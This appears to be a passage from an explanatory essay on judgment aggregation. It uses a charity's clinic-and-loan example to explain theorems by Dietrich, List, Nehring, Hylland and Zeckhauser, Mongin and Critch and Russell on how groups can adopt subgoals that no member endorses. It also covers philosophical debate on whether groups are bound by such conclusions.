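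| | Open the clinic? | Does it need a loan? | Borrow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members 1 and 2 | Yes (4 votes) | No (2 votes) | No |
| Members 3 and 4 | No (2 votes) | Yes (4 votes) | No |
| Member 5 | No (1 vote) | No (1 vote) | No |
| Charity | Yes, 4 to 3 | Yes, 4 to 3 | Yes |

With equal votes, both premises would have failed by three to two. Nehring proves that a group that respects unanimity must use the same voting rule for every premise if voting on each premise treats yes and no alike, as weighted majority voting does. The weights can differ between premises only if the same coalitions win on each. Among three people, for example, weights of 3, 2 and 2 have the same effect as equal votes, because any two members outvote the third.

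In the simplest case, the conclusion requires both premises. Suppose some coalition can carry the first premise but not the second. If its members vote yes on the second and everyone else votes no, the second premise fails. Since the rule treats yes and no alike, everyone else could have carried that premise by voting yes. So the group can accept both premises even if no member does, because the coalition can carry the first and the other members can carry the second.

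A group can give its experts some extra power if it stops treating yes and no equally. The charity could decide on the clinic by a majority of all members, and accept that a loan is necessary only if a majority of all members and a majority of the planners agree. The planners could then block the second premise, but they couldn't get it accepted on their own. Any two majorities of all members overlap, so somebody accepts both premises whenever the charity borrows.

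Nehring's theorem and Dietrich and List's cover some of the same cases, but each also covers cases the other doesn't. Suppose a group acts if it accepts any of four sets of premises: a, b and c; a, b and d; a, c and e; or b, c and f. No minimal conflict links d and e, so the agenda isn't connected and Dietrich and List's Theorem 1 doesn't apply. Nehring's theorem still shows that the group can't both give d and e to separate experts and respect unanimity. Dietrich and List's theorem, unlike Nehring's, allows for decisions that the premises don't settle and for premises whose acceptance can count against acting.

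### What "if" means in the means-end premise

In ordinary speech, "if we open the clinic, we must borrow" is a claim about what opening the clinic would involve. Classical logic uses a weaker *material conditional*, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The sentence then means "either we should not open the clinic, or we should borrow", so anyone who rejects opening the clinic automatically accepts the conditional, whatever they think about loans.

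This would make the planners' vote meaningless. Since they reject the clinic, they would have to accept the conditional even if they were sure donations would cover the whole cost. They would also have to accept "if we open the clinic, we must not borrow". If the charity put both conditionals on its agenda and followed the planners on each, the trustees' approval of the clinic would commit it to both borrowing and not borrowing. A planner could reject the first conditional only by wanting the clinic and opposing the loan.

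Dietrich (2010), in *The possibility of judgment aggregation on agendas with subjunctive implications*, argues that groups usually mean such premises as subjunctive conditionals rather than material ones. As a material conditional, "if the sun stops shining then we burn" is true because the sun goes on shining. On the subjunctive reading, it says that we would burn if the sun did stop, which is false.

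Dietrich makes this precise with a logic that goes back to the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. In this logic, a conditional is true in a situation if its second part is true in all the similar situations where its first part is true. If the first part is true in the actual situation, that situation is one of them. So a member who wants the clinic and thinks it would require a loan still has to accept the loan, but a member who rejects the clinic can answer the conditional either way. The table compares the two readings, using Dietrich's classification of conflicts.

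| Combination of answers | Material reading | Subjunctive reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to the end, yes to the conditional, no to the means | Conflict | Conflict |
| No to the end, no to the conditional | Conflict | Consistent |
| Yes to the means, no to the conditional | Conflict | Consistent |

The charity's problem remains under the better, subjunctive reading. The only conflict left is the one its trustees and planners ran into, and it involves all three statements, so the agenda is still connected and both of Dietrich and List's theorems apply. On the material reading, the charity would face this conflict whenever the trustees wanted the clinic without the loan and the planners wanted neither. On the subjunctive reading, the planners must also believe that the clinic would require a loan, since that is what their yes now expresses.

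The choice of reading matters more for groups in which everyone votes on everything, including the means. Dietrich proves that, on the subjunctive reading, separate votes on an end, a conditional and a means always give consistent results if the threshold for the means is no higher than the sum of the thresholds for the end and the conditional, minus the number of members. A charity with ten members could require eight votes for the clinic, eight for the conditional and six for the loan. If eight members accept each premise, at least six accept both, and those six also accept the loan. On the material reading, the only arrangement that always gives consistent results requires all ten votes for the clinic, one for the conditional and one for the loan.

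These thresholds fall as a plan gets longer. If the loan in turn required the charity to mortgage its building, and that conditional also needed eight votes, the threshold for the mortgage could be at most four. A higher threshold would let the charity approve the loan and the conditional but reject the mortgage. Members who want to set a high threshold for remote subgoals would have to require near-unanimity on every link in the chain. On the material reading, no thresholds work for a chain of this kind.

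### What would have to be true of the members

Dietrich and List also look for conditions under which a group can keep both its specialists and the unanimity principle. Two of the conditions concern the members' attitudes, and only one member has to meet each condition whenever the group decides.

A member *defers* to experts by adopting their answers on the questions they decide. Dietrich and List call the same attitude *empathy* when people have the right to decide a question because it affects them personally. If one member defers to all the other deciders, the group can adopt that member's answers on every question. Those answers match the specialists' answers, include everything that all members accept, and are consistent because the member is consistent.

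In the charity, the opposition to borrowing is no longer unanimous if just one trustee believes the planners about the loan, because that trustee already wants the clinic and so now accepts borrowing. A planner could also break the unanimity, but would have to adopt the trustees' end as well as the other planners' view of the means. Deferring to an expert about costs seems easier to justify than wanting a clinic because somebody else wants it.

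Deferral still allows the charity to take out a loan that all but one of its members oppose. But a trustee who hates debt might instead respond to the planners' advice by giving up the clinic. If enough trustees did so, they would vote the clinic down and the charity would have no reason to borrow. Either outcome removes the conflict, but only if the trustees hear from the planners before they vote.

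The other attitude is *agnosticism*, called *tolerance* when the rights are personal. An agnostic member makes no judgment on the questions that others decide, and holds no other view that could contradict their answers. The specialists' decisions must also be unable to contradict one another, as with the decisions on the clinic and the conditional.

To be agnostic, specialists have to keep an open mind about the subgoal itself, as well as about the premises outside their specialties. A trustee who wants the clinic and lets the planners judge whether it would need a loan can't oppose the loan, since the planners might find it necessary. A planner who thinks the clinic would need a loan can't oppose the loan either, since the trustees might approve the clinic.

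Under a strict division of labour, members consider only their own questions and are agnostic about the rest. The group can then satisfy the theorem and still commit itself to a subgoal no member accepts. Suppose each trustee has a view only about the clinic, and each planner only about what the clinic would require. The charity accepts both premises and so commits itself to a loan. Nobody rejects the loan, so there is no unanimity violation, but nobody endorses it either.

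The remaining condition concerns the questions. The group is safe if no minimal conflict links one specialist's questions to another's. Dietrich and List compare this to people each living on their own Robinson Crusoe island and think it is rare in practice. The trustees' and planners' questions clearly fail this test because the loan connects them. On the subjunctive reading, the charity could disconnect them by taking the loan off the agenda, but it would still end up borrowing, without asking whether anyone agreed.

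If none of these conditions holds, the group has to weaken either the specialists' rights or the unanimity principle. Dietrich and List mention the option of making the rights lapse when they conflict with a unanimous judgment. The charity could put every loan to its full membership and refuse any that nobody supports. After refusing a loan, it would have to either give up the clinic or overrule the planners, and the unanimous vote against borrowing doesn't determine which.

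### Experts who report probabilities

The conflict also arises when members give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. *Respect for experts vs. respect for unanimity* (Herzberg 2017) extends the liberal paradox to *probabilistic opinion pooling*, in which a group combines its members' probabilities into probabilities of its own. Herzberg (2021) published a corrigendum to the article.

Experts' probabilities can conflict with a probability that everyone agrees on. Suppose the charity's loan will pay off only if demand for the clinic lasts and the builder stays solvent. The charity takes the probability that demand will last from an expert on demand, and the probability that the builder will stay solvent from an expert on construction.

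| | Demand will last | The builder will stay solvent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand expert | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Construction expert | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Charity, following its experts | 90% | 90% | At least 80% |

Each expert's probabilities are coherent, and both experts give the loan a 10% chance of paying off. But if each condition has only a 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is at most 20%. The charity must therefore give the loan at least an 80% chance of paying off, or depart from an expert's estimate for one of the conditions.

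Herzberg discusses two ways to escape the result, both similar to those for yes-or-no judgments. The group can limit itself to combinations of opinions in which the experts' rights can't conflict, or it can avoid agendas on which every issue depends on every other.

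## Proofs about averaging probabilities and values separately

When a group takes majority votes on only an end and a means-end belief, the results never commit it to a subgoal that no member endorses. This guarantee no longer holds when members give numbers and the group averages them. Suppose two people are deciding whether to acquire a resource that would cost each of them 2. Each person puts a value on the end and estimates the chance that the resource would achieve it. Multiplying the value by the chance gives the expected gain.

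| | Value of the end | Chance of achieving it | Expected gain | Worth a cost of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | No |
| Member 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | No |
| Group, using averages | 5.5 | 0.5 | 2.75 | Yes |

Member 1 badly wants the end but doubts that the resource would help. Member 2 thinks the resource would probably work but hardly cares about the end. Someone with the average of their views would want the end fairly badly, give the resource an even chance of working, and accept the subgoal, but neither member holds those views. The group accepts a subgoal that both members reject at any cost between 1 and 2.75. Adding a third member who agreed with Member 2 about everything wouldn't prevent this, since the average value would be 4, the average chance 0.63 and the group's expected value 2.53.

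### How far the group departs from its members

Let vᵢ be the value that member i puts on the end, pᵢ the chance that member i gives the resource of achieving it, and v̄ and p̄ the group's averages. The *covariance* of value and belief is the average of (vᵢ − v̄)(pᵢ − p̄). It is negative when the members who care most about the end tend to have the least faith in the means. Multiplying out the brackets gives

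cov(v, p) = average of vᵢpᵢ − v̄p̄.

The first term on the right is the members' average expected gain, and the second is the group's figure. Therefore

group's figure − members' average = −cov(v, p).

In the example, Member 1's value is 4.5 above the average and their probability is 0.4 below it, while Member 2's value is 4.5 below and their probability is 0.4 above. Multiplying the two deviations gives −1.8 for each member, so the covariance is −1.8. The group's expected value of 2.75 therefore exceeds the members' average expected value of 0.95 by 1.8.

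A group can acquire a resource that every member refuses only if the covariance between the members' probabilities and values is negative. Otherwise the group's expected gain is no higher than the members' average, so at least one member expects to gain as much as the group does. The group's expected gain must also exceed the cost while every member's stays below it, which a negative covariance doesn't guarantee. The gap between the group's expected gain and the members' average can't exceed half the standard deviation of their values, since probabilities can't have a standard deviation above one half. If the members value the end about equally, the group's expected gain therefore can't be far above their average.

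When there is one end and all members share the same cost, averaging never leads to the opposite error, in which the group refuses a resource that every member endorses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, v̄p̄ is at least the square of the average of √(vᵢpᵢ). If every member's expected gain, vᵢpᵢ, exceeds the cost, then so does that square, and therefore so does the group's figure, v̄p̄.

### Comparing values between members

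Everyone's probabilities run from 0 to 1, but values have no natural unit. Member 1 would make the same choices if the end were worth 1 and the cost were 0.2, since only the ratio between them matters. With those numbers, the average value is 1 and the group's expected gain is 0.5, which is less than the average cost of 1.1, so the group refuses. The original result therefore depends on a unit of value meaning the same for both members. Money could serve as the unit only if a dollar matters equally to everyone.

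The same issue affects the economist John Harsanyi's famous 1955 argument for adding up values. He assumed that a group and its members all maximize expected utility, that they agree about probabilities, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. He proved that the group's utilities must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Mongin (1994) thought the theorem would be less significant if comparing one person's utility with another's needed a separate justification.

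### Disagreement about the facts alone

In an example from Nehring, two partners differ only in their beliefs. They will share the profits of an investment equally, and each wants the highest expected profit. The investment pays back ten times the outlay if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise, so it is worth making if the chance of both happening is above 10%.

| | First event | Second event | Both | Invest? |
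|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner 1 | 90% | 10% | 9% | No |
| Partner 2 | 10% | 90% | 9% | No |
| Group, using averages | 50% | 50% | 25% | Yes |

Each partner expects to get back 90 cents for each dollar, while the group expects $2.50. The covariance formula applies here too, with the two probabilities in place of value and belief. Their covariance is −0.16, which accounts for the difference between 9% and 25%.

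The partners could instead average their probabilities that both events will happen, which gives 9%. But the group would then believe that each event has a 50% chance and that the second would have only an 18% chance if the first happened, even though both partners think the events are unrelated. Nehring also objects that the group's verdict on the investment would no longer follow from its views on the two events.

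Other averaging rules work for some decisions but not others. The geometric mean of 90% and 10% is 30%, and 30% of 30% is 9%, so a group that used geometric means would refuse to invest. But if either event were enough for success, each partner would put the chance at 91% and the group would put it at 51%. The group would then turn down an investment that needed a 60% chance of success, even though both partners wanted it.

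Medians work for two events if the number of members is odd, because the majorities at or above the two medians overlap. The same reasoning covers a value and a belief, but like majority voting, it fails with three events. Suppose three events must all happen, and each of three members gives a different one a 10% chance and the other two 90% each. Every member puts the chance of success at 8%, but multiplying the medians gives 73%.

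Nehring's Proposition 14 shows that for some decisions, no rule works if it settles each probability separately and ignores who gave which estimate. Suppose a charity's loan will pay off if at least one of three projects succeeds, and each project needs both lasting demand and a solvent builder. All three members regard the six conditions as independent. The table gives their estimates in two cases.

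| | Case 1: Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Case 2: Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic: demand | 60% | 10% | 10% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Clinic: builder | 60% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| School: demand | 10% | 60% | 10% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| School: builder | 10% | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Shelter: demand | 10% | 10% | 60% | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Shelter: builder | 10% | 10% | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
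| At least one project succeeds | 37% | 37% | 37% | 13% | 13% | 13% |

In both cases, one member gives each condition a 60% chance and the other two give it 10%. The charity must therefore reach the same six probabilities, and the same decision, in both. If the loan needs a 25% chance of paying off, everyone wants it in the first case and nobody wants it in the second, so the charity goes against all its members in one of them. With suitable numbers in place of 60% and 10%, the same contradiction arises for any required chance between 0 and 100%.

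The charity's error depends on the rule and the terms of the loan. With simple averages, the chance that at least one project succeeds is 20% in both cases. If the loan requires a 25% chance, the charity refuses it in the first case, even though everyone wants it. If the loan requires only a 15% chance, the charity takes it in the second case, even though everyone opposes it.

### The theorem of Hylland and Zeckhauser

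Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, prove that better weights can't solve the problem in general, even though rescaling Member 1's values reversed the group's decision in the first example. Their group maximizes expected utility, using probabilities that depend only on the members' probabilities and utilities that depend only on the members' utilities. A group that voted on its goals and took its probabilities from a betting market would separate them in a similar way. If all members hold the same probabilities, the group must adopt them. The procedure must also be Pareto-optimal, meaning that the group never chooses an option when every member prefers another available one. The only procedures that meet all these conditions make one member a dictator over the group's probabilities.

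A bet shows the problem with separate aggregation. Suppose Member 1 gives some event a 10% chance, Member 2 gives it 90%, and the group settles on 50%. Because the group's belief can't depend on its members' values, it stays at 50% whatever is at stake for them. Suppose a plan would affect them as follows.

| | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Expected result at the member's own probability | Expected result at the group's 50% |
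|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | +3 | −1 | −0.6 | +1 |
| Member 2 | −1 | +3 | −0.6 | +1 |

Both members reject the plan, but at a probability of 50% it looks good for each of them. The group will therefore adopt it whatever weight it gives each member's gains, as long as it counts them as gains.

The group can likewise accept a plan that every member rejects whenever its probabilities differ from those of every member. For any two different sets of probabilities, some pattern of gains and losses has a negative expected value under one and a positive expected value under the other. We can therefore choose gains and losses for each member that have a negative expected value under that member's probabilities and a positive one under the group's. To avoid every such plan, the group must adopt some member's probabilities. By Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem, it must be the same member every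 time.

### Why one set of beliefs and one set of values is too much to ask

In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin gets similar results without assuming that the group forms its beliefs and values by separate procedures, so letting its beliefs depend on its members' values may not avoid the problem. He takes one fixed set of members' views and asks whether any expected-utility ranking for the group respects their unanimous preferences. The group must have one set of probabilities and one scale of values that stays the same whatever happens.

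If a group's two members have different probabilities, and their values aren't just rescaled or reversed versions of each other, the group can respect their shared strict preferences only by copying both the probabilities and the values of one member. Mongin also considers a stronger condition, under which the group must favor an option if one member prefers it and the other is indifferent. Even copying a member fails this condition, because the copied member may be indifferent when the other is not. A larger group must adopt one member's probabilities if the members' values vary enough, and one member's values if their probabilities vary enough.

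The conflict arises because, in Mongin's setting, a group that respects unanimity must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities. Suppose the two members from the earlier example, who disagree about whether a resource would achieve their end, have equal weight. The group is also choosing between a new office, worth 4 to Member 1 and nothing to Member 2, and a van, worth 1 to Member 2 and nothing to Member 1. Its choice can depend on whether the resource achieves the end.

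| | Office | Van | Group prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the resource achieves the end | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | Van |
| If it doesn't | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | Office |

Neither member's view of the office or the van depends on what happens with the resource, but the group's ranking does, because each member's wishes count for more in the outcomes that member thinks likely. No fixed scale of values could produce such a ranking.

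### Averaging expected gains

If the group can accept values that shift in this way, it can average its members' expected gains. The average for the original two members is 0.95, so the group refuses to pay 2. If every member's expected gain is below the cost, the average must be too, so a group using this rule never acquires a resource that everyone refuses. This also holds for several ends and for any positive weights.

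Averaging expected gains is a conclusion-based procedure that uses numbers instead of votes. It has the usual drawback that the group reaches a verdict on each option but forms no separate belief about whether the option would work. The group's choices reveal only the product of probability and value in each state of the world. If we doubled the relative probability of a state and halved the value of everything in it, the group would choose as before. A planner who asked the group how likely the resource was to work would therefore get no definite answer.

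Mongin proves that if values may vary freely with the state of the world, such sums are the only rankings that respect unanimity. He doesn't consider this a satisfactory solution, because without definite probabilities "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox". He also tries a compromise in which values may vary but hypothetical choices determine the probabilities. This again produces a dictator for any set of states in which the members' values differ enough.

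### Acting for people who disagree

A robot or a corporation can apply this kind of sum over a series of decisions. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider an agent that acts for several people with different beliefs and values. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each gets 20 if the robot splits the cake, but expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green.

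A robot that looked at the cake and then maximized a fixed weighted sum of their utilities couldn't follow the second policy, because no fixed weight would make it give the whole cake to Alice when it was red and to Bob when it was green. If Alice's weight were between one third and two thirds, the robot would split the cake.

Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some starting weights, it does two things at every step. It estimates how well an action serves each person using that person's own beliefs, and it multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what the agent has observed so far. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, observing a red cake changes the ratio to nine to one in Alice's favor. If they had the same beliefs, the ratio would never change, and the result would be Harsanyi's fixed sum.

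Such an agent behaves as if either Alice or Bob were right about all facts and values, and it were gradually learning which. Its beliefs are, in a sense, about whole outlooks, so it never combines one person's probabilities with another's values. It would refuse the resource on behalf of the two members in the first example, because it would multiply each member's value by that member's own probability (10 by 0.1 for Member 1, and 1 by 0.9 for Member 2). In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple version of this agent and observed its priorities shift in a small simulated environment.

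The arrangement works like a bet, so someone loses. If the cake turns out to be green, Alice gets nothing, and the agreement lasts only if she still accepts it. The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have finished revising their own in response.

### Weakening the unanimity condition

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, keep beliefs and values separate and limit the unanimity condition instead. Their main example reverses the case of the unwanted subgoal: two men both want a duel because each expects to win. They argue that a group needn't follow a unanimous preference that rests on contradictory beliefs, so they apply their condition only to options whose outcome probabilities all members agree on. If every member is indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. They prove that a group meets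 this condition exactly when its probabilities are a weighted sum of its members' probabilities and its values are a weighted sum of its members' values.

This theorem supports the procedure that produced the 2.75. The two members disagree about the chance that the resource would work, so the condition doesn't require the group to respect their joint refusal. Gilboa and colleagues cite a similar example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, in which every expert prefers one option but the experts' average probabilities and utilities favor another. Raiffa thought the averages were the better guide. Groups whose members share either their values or their beliefs keep some protection, because the covariance is then zero. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2022) uses another restricted condition, which concerns sequences of options for which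 the members' probabilities get closer and closer to one another.

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, objects that a group that averages its members' probabilities doesn't learn consistently. In one example, one person gives three possibilities chances of 85%, 5% and 10%, and another gives them 15%, 15% and 70%. The averages are 50%, 10% and 40%. Everyone then learns that the third possibility is false. If the group updates its averages by Bayes' rule, it gives the first possibility an 83% chance. But if the members update first, they give it 94% and 50%, which average to 72%. Such a group can't stick to its plans, and others can exploit it with a series of bets on which it is sure to lose overall.

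Dietrich's solution averages the members' values but combines their probabilities geometrically. With equal weights and two members, the group multiplies their probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. It then gives the first possibility an 80% chance after the news, whether the members update before or after combining their views. Dietrich proves that, apart from the choice of weights, this is the only rule that meets three conditions when the members' values are fixed. The group must update by Bayes' rule, its preferences must vary continuously with those of its members, and it must respect unanimous indifference whenever all members have the same beliefs about everything.

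This doesn't help the two members who refused the resource. Their probabilities of success, 0.1 and 0.9, combine to 0.3, and so do their probabilities of failure. Rescaling the two results so that they sum to 1 makes both 0.5, so the group's figure is again 2.75.

The two approaches give different results for Nehring's investment. Both partners give it a 9% chance of success, so Gilboa and colleagues' condition applies, and averaging the partners' probabilities for each combination of events also gives 9%. Dietrich's condition doesn't apply, because the partners reach 9% from opposite beliefs about the two events. His rule gives all four combinations of events the same probability, so the group puts the chance of success at 25% and invests.

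## Arguments over whether the group is bound by the result

The proofs show when a group's votes and its rule of inference yield a subgoal that no member accepts, but not whether the group must then pursue it. The charity's votes, for example, imply that it should take out a loan that every trustee and planner opposes. It can't coherently plan to open the clinic and believe that this requires a loan while refusing to borrow. It could restore coherence by borrowing, giving up the clinic, or reconsidering whether the loan is necessary.

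### Taking the means or giving up the end

Philosophers have studied the same problem in a single person. John Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, describes the minimum rationality requires of someone with an end. If she believes that the end will come about only if some means does, and that the means will come about only if she now intends it, then she must intend the means. The last condition excludes means she expects to come about anyway. In Broome's example, the Queen has to be awake at six to catch a plane, but she will already be up at five to feed the corgis, so she can be perfectly rational without intending to be awake at six.

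Philosophers read the word "must" here in two ways. On the *narrow-scope* view, anyone who has the end and the belief can comply only by intending the means. On the *wide-scope* view, which Broome holds, the requirement is to avoid combining the end and the belief with a failure to intend the means, so a person can comply by giving up the end, giving up the belief or intending the means.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), Niko Kolodny and John Brunero illustrate the difference with a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If people ought to do whatever rationality requires, the narrow-scope view implies that he ought to intend the murder. On the wide-scope view, he can give up power instead. Broome adds that an end may be "pointless, stupid or harmful", and that adopting it does not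 by itself create a reason to pursue it.

The philosopher Joseph Raz argues that the two views are not so easy to separate, because if we had a reason to satisfy the wide-scope requirement, anyone who had the end would have a reason to take the means. Broome rejects this step and points out that the same pattern of inference fails for necessity. It is necessarily true that if Tom is a bachelor, he is unmarried. Tom is a bachelor, but it doesn't follow that he is necessarily unmarried, since he could have married last year.

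On the narrow-scope view, the charity must borrow, whatever its members think of loans. On the wide-scope view, it may refuse the loan if it gives up at least one of the two premises it voted for. A group that has agreed to borrow whenever both premises pass has the same options, and it can also withdraw the agreement.

The wide-scope view also has difficulties, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* collects. One is that the three ways out don't seem equally rational. If the charity decided that the clinic could do without a loan merely because nobody liked loans, that would be wishful thinking, much like Nehring's court denying negligence to justify refusing damages. Giving up the clinic is more reasonable, but it looks like escaping the requirement rather than meeting it.

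The wide-scope view also has trouble with ends that an agent can't change. Suppose the charity's founding deed obliges it to run a clinic, and the planners' figures are beyond dispute. The charity can then be coherent only by borrowing. If it ought to be coherent, and ought to take any necessary means to what it ought to do, then it ought to borrow, which is the narrow-scope answer. The philosopher Michael Bratman replies that we have a reason to be coherent because we have a reason to govern ourselves. He thinks someone who can't revise an end isn't governing himself in that part of his life, so the reason no longer applies there. But a person who doesn't know that his end is fixed could still reflect carefully and decide to take the means, which looks like self-government.

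Fixed ends are common among groups, since trusts, appointments committees and public bodies often receive their purposes from outside. If Bratman's reply extends to such groups, a committee that can't question its goal has no reason of this kind to adopt a means that all its members reject. It might have other reasons, such as a legal duty.

Kolodny doubts that coherence as such gives anyone a reason to do anything. He thinks that when we tell people they are being incoherent, we point to something they already believe they have reason to change. They may be wrong about what they have reason to change, but they ought at least to work it out. The charity has voted on two premises but has formed no view about which of its attitudes to give up. If it asked its members, they might all say that it should stay out of debt and drop the clinic.

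Broome is undecided about whether the requirements of rationality always come with reasons to satisfy them. In *Is rationality normative?*, Broome (2007) observes that Catholicism requires people to abstain from meat on Fridays, but we can still ask whether anyone has a reason to abstain. He asks the same about rationality, and finds no satisfactory argument that such reasons always exist. A group's procedure is also a source of requirements, so the charity's rules can require it to take a loan without giving it any reason to.

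### Which means the premises support

Broome's requirement applies only to means that a person believes are necessary. Kolodny and Brunero imagine someone who intends to go to Alaska and believes that flying would get him there. He can coherently refuse to fly, because he could go by sea. The charity's position likewise depends on whether it has accepted that the loan is necessary to its goal or only that the loan would achieve it.

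| What the charity believes | Is it incoherent to want the clinic and refuse the loan? |
|---|---|
| The loan would be enough to open the clinic | No, if there may be another way |
| The loan would help | No |
| The loan is the best way to open the clinic | Yes, according to Broome |
| The clinic needs the loan, and the charity has to decide on it now | Yes |

Strictly necessary means are rare. Marcin Lewiński (2014), in *Practical reasoning in argumentative polylogues*, quotes Broome's admission of this and adds a category of *conducive* means, which are neither necessary nor sufficient but move us towards the goal. Buying a ticket is a sensible step towards visiting Venice, though you could hitch-hike instead, and the ticket won't get you there unless you also arrange time off work. Acquiring resources is usually like buying the ticket. Money helps with nearly any project, but a project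 rarely needs a particular sum from a particular source, and money alone doesn't complete it.

So the belief that a resource would help doesn't oblige a group to acquire it. In most of the examples, an agreed rule creates that obligation. Without their rule, the employees could have accepted all three points and still looked for a cheaper device.

Some philosophers extend the requirement beyond necessary means. Brunero contrasts the usual version with a theory by Sergio Tenenbaum that also covers sufficient and contributory means. Broome thinks rationality also requires us to intend what we believe to be the best means, but according to Lewiński he never managed to specify what counts as "best". A group can also lack a best means. If majorities in the charity prefer a loan to an appeal for donations, the appeal to a sale of land, and the sale to the loan, the charity has no best means to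 adopt. Even a member who considers the loan the best way to open the clinic may prefer to have no clinic.

Whether the group is bound also depends on timing. A student who intends to earn a doctorate will eventually have to submit paperwork, but she needn't intend to submit it today. If the charity won't need the loan until next year, it can keep planning the clinic without yet deciding whether to borrow, and the members have until then to object.

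Even a necessary means may not be worth taking. In an example that Kolodny and Brunero take from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, and to do so he has to accept the commission. But if he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review, so perhaps he shouldn't accept. A charity that would probably fail to open its clinic after borrowing the money has a similar reason not to borrow. A way of achieving a subgoal can also defeat the larger goal. Someone who has to bake a loaf and a cake could bake a giant loaf, but this would use up the flour for the cake.

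Finally, a necessary means may be intolerable. In another of Kolodny and Brunero's cases, a college needs unanimous approval to change its policy, and an old don resists every change, so improving the policy requires killing him. The natural conclusion is that the college shouldn't improve the policy, rather than that it ought to kill the don, because having to kill him is a strong reason against the improvement. A judgment about an end therefore isn't final until someone has considered the means. A group that votes on its ends first and never returns to them treats those judgments as final too early.

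### Holding a group to its word

Broome's requirement concerns attitudes held at a single time, so Pettit's political party could satisfy it by going back on either of its earlier promises. If groups did this whenever their votes had an unwelcome implication, they would never have to pursue a subgoal that all their members rejected. Pettit's case for letting the premises decide is an argument against doing this routinely.

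Pettit argues that a group can't judge each question afresh, because its past decisions constrain its new ones. If it contradicts what it has already accepted, its actions will conflict, and neither its members nor outsiders will take its purpose seriously. It must therefore keep its judgments consistent as a group. It could do this by cancelling an earlier judgment whenever a new one conflicted with it, but then nobody could predict its conduct from its decisions. Pettit concludes that the group must often let its past commitments settle new questions.

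Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023) explains why outsiders can hold a group to its word. A person who reports an intention and then fails to act on it can claim that she misread her own mind or that she changed it. A group can't use the first excuse, because its authorized statements create its attitudes rather than describe ones it already had. If the group also pledges to do something, it gives up the second excuse. It has good reason to make such pledges, since it depends on creditors, customers and workers who need to rely on it.

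This argument supports a general policy, and Pettit allows that a group may occasionally revoke an earlier judgment. Similarly, Raz and Broome agree that although individuals have reason to be rational agents, because of the good things they can achieve that way, it doesn't follow that they have reason to satisfy every requirement of rationality on every occasion. A subgoal that every member rejects is an obvious candidate for an exception.

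How strongly the premises bind the group also depends on who has relied on them. If the charity has promised the town a clinic, dropping the clinic breaks the promise. If it has only voted in a closed meeting, it loses little by changing its mind. Either way, it has not promised anyone that it will borrow.

Some theorists think that groups shouldn't decide on their reasons. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List describes a view on which a group need only agree on what to do, because its members may never agree on why and may find one another's reasons offensive. He imagines a legislature in which everyone wants to protect a natural habitat, but a majority rejects every proposed reason for doing so. The legislators protect the habitat if they vote only on whether to protect it, but if they insist on a reason that the legislature accepts, they have none. On the opposing view,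 people are entitled to ask a group why it acts, and a group that hasn't decided on its reasons can't answer.

Pettit's reply is that avoiding reasons only postpones the problem, because a group's past decisions about actions will eventually constrain it too.

### What a unanimous refusal reveals

If everyone in a group refuses what its premises imply, the group may have left something important off its list of premises. This is a serious objection to following the premises, but its strength depends on why the members refuse. In Pettit's example, each employee refuses because they voted no on one of the three listed issues. Anyone who had seen those votes could have predicted the refusals, so the refusals are no further evidence that a premise is missing.

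The situation is different when a group takes majority votes on only two premises, such as that the clinic is worth having and that it needs a loan. If both pass, at least one member accepts both. If every member still opposes the loan, the reason for that member's opposition can't be found in the recorded answers. Either their views are inconsistent or they have an objection that nobody has put to a vote, perhaps that the interest is too high or that the charity once promised its donors never to go into debt.

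If the group adds the missing objection to the list, it becomes a third premise that a majority can vote down, as happened to C's objection that the pay cut was unbearable. If the members regard some objections as absolute, as they might with a legal prohibition, the group also has to let a single member's objection of that kind block the plan. Nehring's arrangement does this by requiring simple majorities on two premises and unanimity on the third.

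### Reconsidering before the group acts

A group can also check its votes for conflicts before it acts on them. Pettit, in line with his work with List, describes a *straw-vote procedure* for doing this. The members vote on each issue as it comes up. If the result is consistent with their earlier votes, they adopt it provisionally. If it isn't, they identify the smallest set of conflicting votes, discuss them, and reject at least one.

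The charity's conflicting votes are that it should open the clinic, that the clinic needs a loan, and that it shouldn't borrow. The procedure gives none of them priority. The trustees might decide that the clinic isn't worth a debt, the planners might find a cheaper building, or some members might come to accept the loan. The wide-scope view allows the same three resolutions, and the members choose among them knowing what their votes imply.

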